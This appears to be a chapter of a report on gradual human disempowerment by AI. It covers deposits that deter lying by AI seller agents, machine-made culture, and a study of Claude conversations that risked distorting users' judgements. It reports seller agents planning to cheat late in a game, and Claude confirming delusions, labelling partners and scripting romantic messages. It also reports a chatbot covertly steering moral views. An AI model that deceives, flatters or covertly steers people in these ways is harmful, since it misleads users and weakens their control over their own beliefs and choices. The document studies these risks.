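The only honest seller is like the fish farm that filters alone. She loses sales for being honest, and her customers still hear false claims from the other sellers. The outcome will change only if lying becomes unprofitable for all the sellers at once.

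Liability can make deception unprofitable. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents bought and sold goods. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one. Customer ratings alone did not prevent cheating, and every seller planned to cheat towards the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter. Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which went to the buyer if a challenge proved the claim false, so a seller caught lying this way lost $2 overall.

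Like the inspectors in the AI race, buyers can deter lying by catching only some of it. If they expose more than a quarter of false claims, lying earns less on average than the $4 from honesty. When deposits were available, fraudulent sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' benefit nearly doubled. Sellers as a group therefore gained from a rule that punished them for lying, though no single seller could have imposed it on the others.

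The deposits were voluntary, so a seller could still earn $6 from a lie if buyers accepted claims made without a deposit. They also worked poorly when Lei and colleagues put sellers under pressure from a price war. Fraudulent sales then averaged 8.0, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone, a difference well within the variation between runs.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, but the law can deter deception only if someone discovers it. An online marketplace usually cannot check whether a jacket is waterproof, and sees only which sellers buyers complain about. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's rating when complaints exceed the number that an honest seller would receive by mistake. The penalty is larger for highly rated sellers, because buyers are less likely to question sellers they trust. In their simulation, this protected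 buyers without harming honest sellers. The AI merchants became much more honest when a fall in their rating also triggered a reminder to reconsider their behavior.

Fact-checking works earlier, by changing what the audience rewards. If warnings reduced the success of pitches with a false detail from 60 to 40 percent in the example above, one round of training would lower the rate of false details from 2 to about 1.6 percent, and repeated rounds would remove them. But the warning has to reach people before they choose, so a correction published a week after an election can't affect the vote.

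A fact-checker also cannot refute a slogan such as "the system is broken", and a voter who regrets her choice cannot claim a deposit. AI companies can refuse to help train models for campaigns. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system rejected the job, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks. But Qwen and Llama are free to download, so a campaign could train either without asking anyone.

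## Machine-made text, music and ideas in human culture

Until now, songs, recipes and beliefs have survived only if people learned them, liked them enough to keep them and passed them on. AI systems can now write songs, choose which ones to recommend, and read and repeat what other AI systems have written. In El and Zou's experiments, a language model simulated the audience. As machines do more of this work, human approval may have less influence on which ideas survive.

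### Why ideas have needed people

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat ideas somewhat as biologists treat genes. People copy ideas with small changes, and some versions spread further than others. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay based on a talk, Kulveit gives the example of Black Forest cake. One version of the recipe may spread because it tastes better, and another because it looks good in photographs. But a recipe would not spread if it were millions of words long, because nobody would copy it, or if it killed the people who cooked it.

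Beliefs face a similar limit. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The Xhosa recovered and now number more than nine million, but Kulveit knows of nobody who still holds the belief.

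The limit rules out only the worst ideas. An ideology that directs its harm at outsiders can last a long time because its followers survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes the limit in economic terms. Culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but it would no longer have to if AI made human labour obsolete.

Kulveit compares the spread of ideas among AI systems to a disease that jumps between species. A virus that kills people too quickly spreads poorly among them, but one that lives mainly in another animal and only occasionally infects people can survive however deadly it is to them. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems would likewise not depend on keeping people alive. Kulveit thinks the successful ideas are more likely to be those that persuade people to spend their resources on having AI spread them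 further, and he doesn't expect mass self-destruction like that of the Xhosa.

AI systems have already kept a recipe in circulation that cooks would have dropped. In May 2024, Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, a suggestion it had taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited her article as a reason to add an eighth of a cup of glue.

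One reader objected to this argument by pointing out that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people in order to spread, yet world culture has not become hostile to the Xhosa. Without pressure to suit a group, culture should become indifferent to it, which is much less alarming. This is a good reason to doubt that machine culture would turn against people in particular. But the ideas that spread without the Xhosa spread among other people, who also need food and clean water, so the Xhosa benefit from limits that protect everyone. AI systems don't share those needs, so a machine culture that was indifferent to people could still harm them if machines and people competed for the same land or electricity.

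*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that ideas would change faster, as well as under different pressures. A society may take years to learn to recognise a new kind of fraud or cult, while AI systems could produce and test new versions in hours. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described a later stage in which people would compete for cultural influence with beings more interesting and charismatic than themselves. A family living quietly on an acre of land might come to look selfish, because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds that seemed more deserving.

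### Does the wider loss begin with culture?

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that the wider loss of human influence begins in culture. He defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents displace the ways people produce, select, pass on and contest ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people or responds to their preferences, and people can no longer tell that this has happened. AI can displace authors by writing more cheaply, and editors by deciding what reaches whom. It can also replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe, which Sahoo considers the deepest of these changes.

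People use their values to govern the economy and the state, so he expects a distorted culture to produce distorted politics. Bad politics then leads to weak regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further. Kulveit makes a related point about the Xhosa, who would have voted to kill the cattle if asked. Votes and money do little to protect people whose preferences have been shaped against their own interests.

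This is a good argument that a cultural loss would make other losses harder to resist, but it does not show that culture comes first. A firm can replace its accountants with software without anyone's values changing, and oil money helped autocrats without first changing what their subjects believed. Sahoo argues that the process has already begun because recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but he cites only one work, from 2014, which is far too little evidence for so large a claim.

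He also argues that people do not notice cultural loss the way they notice a lost wage, because their tastes change and they simply like different things. If so, people's contentment does not show that nothing has been lost, and the theory is difficult to test because it fits both happy and angry listeners. For now, many people do object. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, and 67 percent said that AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music production (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

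### Many uploads and few listeners

Machines can supply a great deal of culture that hardly anyone notices. The streaming service Deezer detects fully AI-generated music and publishes figures on both uploads and listening. According to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026), Deezer received around 10,000 such tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 a day in April 2026, when they made up 44 percent of all new music. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the daily number was close to 90,000 by October, and that more than half of new tracks were AI-generated on peak days.

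AI-generated tracks received only 1 to 3 percent of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI music gets 2 percent of plays and 85 percent of those are fake, genuine listening to it makes up about 0.3 percent of all plays (0.02 × 0.15).

The gap between uploads and plays has other causes besides a lack of interest. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners have to find them themselves. The upload figure also covers only new music, whereas people play songs from many decades. Most new songs by unknown musicians attract few listeners too. Music that people made with some help from AI does not count as fully AI-generated. Deezer sells its detection tool to other companies, which might lead it to overstate AI uploads but is less likely to lead it to understate plays.

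Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that averages four scores. They measure how much of what people watch, read and hear was made mainly by people, how many decisions about distribution people make, how much people deal with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. The first score weights works by the attention they get, so music on Deezer would score 97 to 99 percent despite the large number of AI-made uploads.

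The average can hide a large change in one score. Suppose the four scores are 0.98, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. If machines take over most of the remaining decisions about distribution and the second score falls to 0.1, the average falls only from 0.745 to 0.695. Sahoo's plan would catch this because it also triggers a review when any one score drops sharply. But the index measures who makes and distributes culture, so it can miss the influence of a machine whose output people rarely choose to read.

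### Chatbot words in human speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for that kind of influence in people's vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people do. Finding these words in an essay proves little, because the writer may have pasted them from ChatGPT, so the researchers studied unscripted speech. The current version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026.

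The estimate of how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT combines the usage of other words that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than estimated, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 63 percent. In a general sample of podcasts it rose by only about 9 percent, and in sports podcasts it fell slightly.

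Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis using false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that the words were coming into fashion anyway.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58 percent of the time if the chatbot had used that word, and 23 percent of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

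People pick up words from one another to a similar extent, so the chatbot's influence on each speaker was not unusual. The difference is that hundreds of millions of people talk to a few models, while even a very talkative person has a limited number of friends. Whether opinions spread as easily as synonyms is another matter, since choosing between "mug" and "cup" costs nothing and few people care about it. (What happens when people let chatbots form their judgments is a separate problem.)

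### More alike, but not by much

If many people get help from the same model, their work may become more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made stories by different writers more similar.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They asked people to write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, with no help, with one AI assistant, or with two that had different roles. Another model picked out the main points of each essay, and the researchers measured how similar the points were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar.

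Average similarity was 0.735 among people who wrote alone, 0.748 among those with one assistant, and 0.737 among those with two. The difference between writing alone and writing with one assistant is small, though chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. Essay quality rose by about a third of a point on a five-point scale with one assistant, and by about a quarter of a point with two.

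The result suggests that the loss of variety depends on how people use AI and is not inevitable. This conclusion is tentative, because the difference between one assistant and two could more easily be due to chance, and the researchers had to exclude about 41 percent of the people they recruited. Writers had only five minutes per essay, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of working with the same assistant for years.

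### When AI systems write for one another

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found very little conversation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and looked like a first glimpse of a culture without people. The study covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days. More than 91 percent of agents that started a discussion never returned to it, and only 3.3 percent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human networks.

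Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, likewise found that agents hardly adapted to those they talked to. An agent's writing seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial instructions. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents, partly contradicts this. Agents posted more after other agents had upvoted them and adopted the habits of particular communities.

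Moltbook is poor evidence of what machines do when left alone, since people could post there too. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a researcher traced several of the most widely shared posts about AI consciousness to human marketing accounts or found that the posts had never existed. The agents also followed instructions that the platform updated periodically. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents changed their behavior at once when given new hard rules, such as limits on posting, but ignored advice. People therefore still had a great deal of influence over the network, but most of it belonged to those who wrote the rules.

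A clearer case of machines passing habits to one another comes from a small public wiki that thousands of AI agents used in June 2026. Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, but later agents could read the messages it left. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that newcomers copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how common it was. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too.

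Names went in and out of fashion within days, for no apparent reason except that some agent had used them first. A simple model reproduced this pattern by having each agent copy recent names and occasionally invent a new one. The same model describes how baby names come and go among people. Machines can evidently have fashions of their own, but these were trivial and brief, so they are not evidence that machines would develop lasting values in the same way.

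### Does machine culture still come from humans?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and people rate their answers during training, so one could say that everything they produce began with humans. People also build their culture from what they inherit. A novelist uses a language and plots that earlier generations made, and nobody calls her work inhuman for that reason. On this view, machine culture continues human culture much as printed books continued handwritten ones.

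A culture can descend from people without their having any further say in it. French descends from Latin, but the Romans have no say in how people in Paris speak today. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, the essay that sets out the three forms, describes the third as a loss by human-originated forces, but also refers to "human-endorsed values" losing influence. An AI system might keep repeating opinions from 2020 that most people have since abandoned. Those opinions would be human in origin but no longer human-endorsed.

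A practical test is whether later changes in what people think still change what machines produce. Suppose people want 40 percent of stories to end happily, but AI models write happy endings for 80 percent. Each year, companies retrain the models on new human writing, which moves the models' output towards people's preferences by a fraction *a* of the gap. People also read the models' stories, which moves people's preferences towards the models' output by a fraction *b* of the gap.

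If nothing else affects either side, both eventually converge on a weighted average of their starting points. The human starting point has a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the models' starting point has the rest. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, the human weight is three quarters, and both sides settle at 50 percent happy endings (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80). With *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.15, the human weight is only a quarter, and both settle at 70 percent.

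The same fraction measures people's influence. If they had initially wanted 60 percent instead of 40, the result would have been 15 points higher in the first case and only 5 points higher in the second. If companies stopped using new human writing, *a* would be 0 and people's original wishes would not affect the result. Everyone would be satisfied in all of these cases, because the stories would match their wishes. The example leaves out that real people also change their minds for reasons of their own.

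On this test, "delve" is an encouraging case. Once speakers recognised it as an AI word, they began to avoid it, and its use in the general sample of podcasts fell to about 35 percent below the predicted level. OpenAI's later models also used it much less, which Yakura and colleagues think was the company's reaction to the word's reputation. However, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less mockery and have stayed more common than before. People can resist an influence only after they notice it, and they notice a change in their habits of thought less easily than a change in vocabulary.

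Machines need to respond to what people want, not just to what they write. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it at length, and their articles could become training data for later models. Sahoo reports that researchers could easily get models from other companies to act like Sydney. Human reactions did affect the models, but an article complaining about Sydney could help preserve the persona.

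### Is a change of values a loss?

Someone who knowingly prefers machine-made songs and can switch back at any time has lost no influence over what she listens to. Musicians may lose an audience, but listeners were never obliged to keep listening to them. In the Ipsos survey, 61 percent of people who stream music said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, while 41 percent wanted to filter it out.

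Many listeners don't know that they have AI-generated music in their playlists. In the same survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent had at least one such track. If the two groups are alike, at least 31 percent of listeners are mistaken (74 + 57 − 100). A single track does not show that AI is taking over musical culture, and some of these listeners might not mind having one. Still, 72 percent said they wanted to know when a service recommends AI music to them.

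Kulveit worries that people might make much larger choices, such as giving their wealth to AI systems they believe are humanity's rightful successors, or plugging themselves into machines that provide constant pleasure. One reader replied that if elections continue and the police still protect property, people who make these choices have merely used their freedom badly. People already waste most of their opportunities, he argued, so such mistakes differ from ordinary ones only in degree.

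He is right that a foolish choice is not in itself disempowerment. But people usually recover from foolish choices because others chose differently and can show them what they missed. If nearly everyone gives up control at about the same time, nobody may be left who is able to reverse it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that humanity steers its culture even now. He argues that modern societies have become more alike, change quickly, and rarely die out through war or famine, so harmful habits can spread unchecked. He calls this cultural drift, and his main example is falling birth rates. He also regards AI systems as descendants of humanity that would inherit much of its culture. He points out that biological descendants would also replace people today and would in time hold values that people today would find strange.

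If Hanson is right about drift, it is unfair to compare machine culture with an ideal in which people decide together what to value. But he and Kulveit both fear what happens when bad ideas no longer die out, and machines that spread ideas without needing people could make this worse. Comparing AI systems to descendants also leaves out important differences. Unlike AI systems, children need food and air as their parents did, and they grow up among people who can argue with them. A few companies train the leading AI systems, and most people have no part in shaping them.

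Others would welcome being replaced by AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. Wiblin raised a philosophical version of this view with Duvenaud. If some things are valuable whatever anyone believes, machines might pursue them after people had lost control, and the future could be good even if no human had endorsed it. AI systems might also have experiences and preferences of their own that deserve weight.

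Duvenaud doesn't believe in values that are independent of what people care about, but his main reply doesn't depend on this. If a future full of machines would be wonderful, people who are still in control can choose to create it. If they lost control by accident, it would be a strange coincidence for them to get the future they would have chosen. He thinks competition is more likely to favour beings that grow for the sake of growing.

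This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the machines' values will be good, because people can give up control later but may not be able to get it back. It is weaker if people would never treat machines fairly. Slave owners, for example, generally did not use their control to reconsider slavery. The reply also depends on people being able to keep control, which Duvenaud himself fears competition will prevent.

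Asking people afterwards whether they are happy cannot settle the dispute, because almost any culture will approve of the changes that produced it. Kulveit expects the loss to "probably feel fine", because the new culture would explain why handing the future to AI was moral progress. Most people today are also glad that their ancestors' views on slavery disappeared, and that change was progress. A better sign is whether people can find out why their values changed and still reject the change if they dislike the reason. They can go back over a good argument that led them to give up a belief, but have nothing comparable to examine if their beliefs shifted because certain phrases held attention slightly longer.

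### Free to write, with less effect

Musicians, writers and translators would lose influence first, followed by communities whose language or customs are rare in the training data. If the process went far enough, humanity as a whole would lose its influence over which ideas survive. A single reader might notice little change, since she never had much effect on the culture.

Some of that influence would go to the companies that train models and choose what to recommend, as the rule changes on Moltbook suggest. It could also go to AI systems, if they developed their own goals, or to no one, if phrases and tunes spread only because machines copied them. The survey suggests that few people want this outcome, though supporters of AI successors do. Fraudsters also help flood the market, without caring about culture.

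Songwriters can lose influence over culture even while they are free to write and publish, because they compete for listeners with tens of thousands of machine-made tracks a day. So far most people don't listen to those tracks, and writers still supply models with new material, so the loss is partial and reversible.

Labels and filters would let people choose knowingly. Deezer already labels AI music and plans to let users exclude it from search results before the end of 2026. But a listener who filters out AI songs still has no influence over what the models write or what other people hear. To restore that influence, developers would have to keep learning from new human writing and from people's considered objections, in more languages and from more communities than they do now. Using several different models could also preserve some variety, if Kumar and colleagues' result with two assistants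 holds up.

Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot and with guaranteed places for minorities, to set binding rules for AI systems with a large cultural reach. New kinds of system would need approval before release. This would give people a say while they can still recognise what they might lose, but a body with that power could also suppress ideas it disliked. The assemblies would meet on 18-month cycles, but fashions on the wiki changed from one day to the next.

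## People who let a chatbot judge and decide for them

Some people ask a chatbot to judge whether a partner is lying or who was right in a quarrel, or to decide what they should text back. Their own beliefs and values may then have less effect on what they do than when they only pick up a word from a chatbot and still decide what to say with it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the first large attempt to measure how often this might be happening. They analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

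### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. "Situationally" means within her circumstances, so a prisoner with few options is not disempowered in this sense if he understands his position and acts on what matters to him. The disempowerment can be temporary, and a single conversation can cause it.

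The paper's main example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland. It might get the facts right but press her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above nature. Or, even if she knows the facts and what she values, it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends to the planners because she is too busy to check it.

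Deference is not disempowering in itself. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice gets the treatment she wants. People can also be disempowered while acting authentically. If a man who loves wildlife campaigns against a building site because a chatbot falsely told him a rare species lives there, he is true to his values but acting on a falsehood. Disempowerment doesn't require diminished agency, meaning less ability to pursue goals, either. Someone who has always cared about creative work might come to care more about job titles because a chatbot kept stressing them, and then pursue promotion very effectively.

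Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By that standard, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

### What the conversations contained

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool that has AI models read conversations and gives people only summaries and totals. A small model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The ratings measure only potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next.

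| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

At the study's rate of 0.076 percent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product, and one person could account for many of the conversations. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

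These rates are approximate. When a person rated 50 conversations on the same scales, the model gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one step 96 percent of the time. Because each scale has only four steps, an error of one step can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1 percent of conversations on software development, which were about 40 percent of the total. The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code. The risk was also higher when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the chatbot, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

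In the cases of reality distortion, Claude more often agreed too readily with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and rarely invented things. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were spying on them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences as proof. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each answer.

A chatbot that agrees with its users can make them more certain without giving them any evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her partner is lying. If an independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time says that he is, she should raise her estimate to 80 percent. A chatbot that agrees with whatever she suspects gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 50. But if she mistakes it for the independent adviser, her estimate will rise to 80 percent after one answer, 94 after a second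 and 98 after a third.

Claude also passed moral judgment on users' partners, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. In other conversations it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users came back for the next one as soon as they had a reply.

About 720 conversations in the sample (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief and, often, acted on it. About 270 (0.018 percent) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users wrote "It wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

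### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had judged, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, though this finding is partly circular because the researchers treated regret as one sign of such action. Approval remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

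This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots, often through a preference model that predicts which answer people would like best. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Selecting answers this way left the rate of disempowering answers about the same. Unlike El and Zou's simulated audiences, which pushed models towards false claims, the preference model did not push Claude towards taking over people's judgements on this test, but it did little to prevent it.

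In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise continued for months, so the releases cannot fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Different people may have started giving feedback. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about those mistakes, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. The trend is therefore weak evidence that chatbots became more disempowering.

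All of these figures come from one chatbot, Claude. *DelusionEval* (2026) found related behaviour in OpenAI's models, using excerpts from 18 people's conversations. It recorded delusional content about 18 percentage points more often from GPT-4o than from the older GPT-4 Turbo. These results show that the problem extends beyond Claude, but the excerpts were not a random sample of ordinary use, so they don't show how common it is elsewhere.

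### Can a satisfied user be disempowered?

The social theorist Steven Lukes argued that contented people can still be under someone's power. Suppose a mayor wants to close a town's bus service. She can do it in three ways, known as the three faces of power. She can win a council vote against the passengers, the kind of open contest that the political scientist Robert Dahl studied. She can keep the buses off the council's agenda so that no vote takes place, a form of power that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described. Or she can get the passengers to want the closure themselves, the form Lukes added, and then there is no conflict to observe. In a line quoted by Social Theory Applied (2013), he asked whether shaping other people's desires is not "the supreme exercise of power".

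If Lukes is right, a thumbs up is not enough to show whether a user has lost influence, because the conversation may have produced her approval. But a critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone's contentment. The critic has to judge what the user would otherwise have wanted, and may substitute his own preferences for hers.

This difficulty is smallest for false beliefs. If a chatbot has convinced a man that his neighbours are spying on him, other people can check whether they are. He wants to be safe, and moving house to escape imaginary spies will not make him safer, even if he is grateful for the advice. If a woman disowns the message she sent, she is the judge of whether it expressed her values. Changed values are much harder to assess, because people tend to approve of the change afterwards, as do whole cultures. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted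 value judgement in their main sample, and it is hard to see how one would appear in a transcript.

Experiments can help because researchers know which way they are pushing people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach while steering people's ratings of an immoral act. The chatbot was to raise ratings that fell below the middle of a nine-point scale and lower those above it, without revealing the direction. The changes lasted. A participant could have come away feeling that she had thought the matter through, even though the direction of her thinking depended on an instruction she never saw.

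That experiment comes close to what Lukes had in mind. Sycophancy is different because the chatbot doesn't push users toward a particular view. If the woman in the earlier example had trusted her partner, it would have told her to go on trusting him. She wants to know whether he is lying, but she is less likely to find out because the chatbot's answer follows what she already thinks rather than the facts. Her situation is much like that of the buyer who chose a silicone case and received a plastic one.

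A satisfied user can therefore be disempowered, and some satisfied users sense some loss of control. In a survey of 153 chatbot users for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 78 percent reported high satisfaction, but only 45 percent reported a strong sense of control.

### Taking advice as an exercise of agency

Asking for advice and following it are both choices. Someone who has a lawyer write a difficult letter still decides what it should achieve and whether to send it, and few people would say she has lost her agency. A shy man who gets help with a message to someone he likes may be acting on his feelings for the first time. Anthropic describes the users in its study as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, since they asked for the scripts and verdicts.

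The study's ratings also can't be used to tell good advice from bad. Telling a user that her partner is abusive and she must leave counts towards value judgement distortion. But if he hits her, this advice may empower her, and a chatbot that only asked her to reflect on her values would fail her. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

Most people seem to stay in charge. In 2026 Anthropic let a Stanford laboratory run its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half, people gave Claude a consequential task, one that affects other people or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of all the conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by an AI system's reasons,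 which can help a person's moral understanding grow, from simply deferring to the system, which can hinder that growth. Their participants trusted human advisers more, but in everyday dilemmas AI advice persuaded them just as much.

This account is convincing for most conversations, but not for those in which the chatbot merely agrees. A person who asks for a second opinion and hears only her own repeated has not taken advice, even though she chose to ask. Delegating is also safer when people can tell that it is going badly. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots seem to leave users free because users can ask for anything, but that chatbots also hide what went into an answer and sound authoritative enough to discourage people from looking elsewhere. A lawyer's client can at least ask another lawyer, but many chatbot users have no professional to ask. Some told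 Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford one.

### What people do afterwards

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, but a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute followed users over time. In the trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people from a representative British sample of 2,302 discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who did, 75 percent later reported following its advice, but it brought no lasting improvement in their well-being. They evidently took the advice seriously, but this does not show that it went against their values, since people also follow sensible advice that leaves them no happier.

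Using a chatbot can also change whom people want to turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 32 to 43 percent, and the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 83 to 72 percent. Neither share changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics.

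Since the researchers chose the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift. It is less clear whether the shift was a loss. In shorter experiments by the same team, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so they may have learned something true about it. But ChatGPT's validation of users' feelings was among the best predictors of a later preference for AI, and validation is pleasant whether or not the user is right. Shi and colleagues asked people about their preferences but did not observe whether they saw less of their friends.

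### From private decisions to gradual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues argue that people will have to compete with teams of a person and an AI system before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. If the person in such a team mostly passes on the AI's judgements, the team's work may express values that no one in it holds. A consultant who approves ten AI-written reports a week without reading them closely could still take clients from one who writes two of her own. Human values would then have less effect on what the reports recommended, even though most would still carry a person's name.

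Losses can also build up within one person's life. Someone who leaves a partner because of a chatbot's verdict makes her next decisions in circumstances that the verdict created. Even so, she keeps her job, her vote and the ability to change her mind. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent, because people also lose the options for acting on their values.

The argument about teams is plausible, but the study offers little direct evidence for it. The worrying conversations were mostly about love, health and beliefs, while software development, where people and AI already work together most closely, was almost free of them. It is also possible that the ratings miss what happens at work. A programmer who accepts code she does not understand has given up some control, but hardly any of it concerns right and wrong. (How to measure influence across a whole society is a separate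 question.)

### Giving up a decision and taking it back

People who are in distress or have no one else to ask lose the most influence over their own lives when they let a chatbot judge and decide for them. Most users lose little or none. Society as a whole would be affected if chatbots moved millions of people in the same direction, as they have begun to do with vocabulary.

Usually nobody gains the influence a user gives up. Anthropic may earn more from users who keep coming back, but it does not choose whom they leave or what they believe. A company or government that secretly steered the answers, as the researchers did with moral ratings, would gain that influence.

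Users want the answers and often ask for them repeatedly, though hardly anyone wants to be misled. Some may want to be told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues say the high ratings could reflect a genuine desire to defer.

Nobody forces these users to let a chatbot take the place of a friend, a therapist or their own deliberation. Unlike a translator whose clients have left, they give up the task themselves and can usually take it back. When they can, the loss is not yet lasting disempowerment. It comes closer for people who say they can't get through a day without the chatbot, or who believe something false and see no reason to question it.

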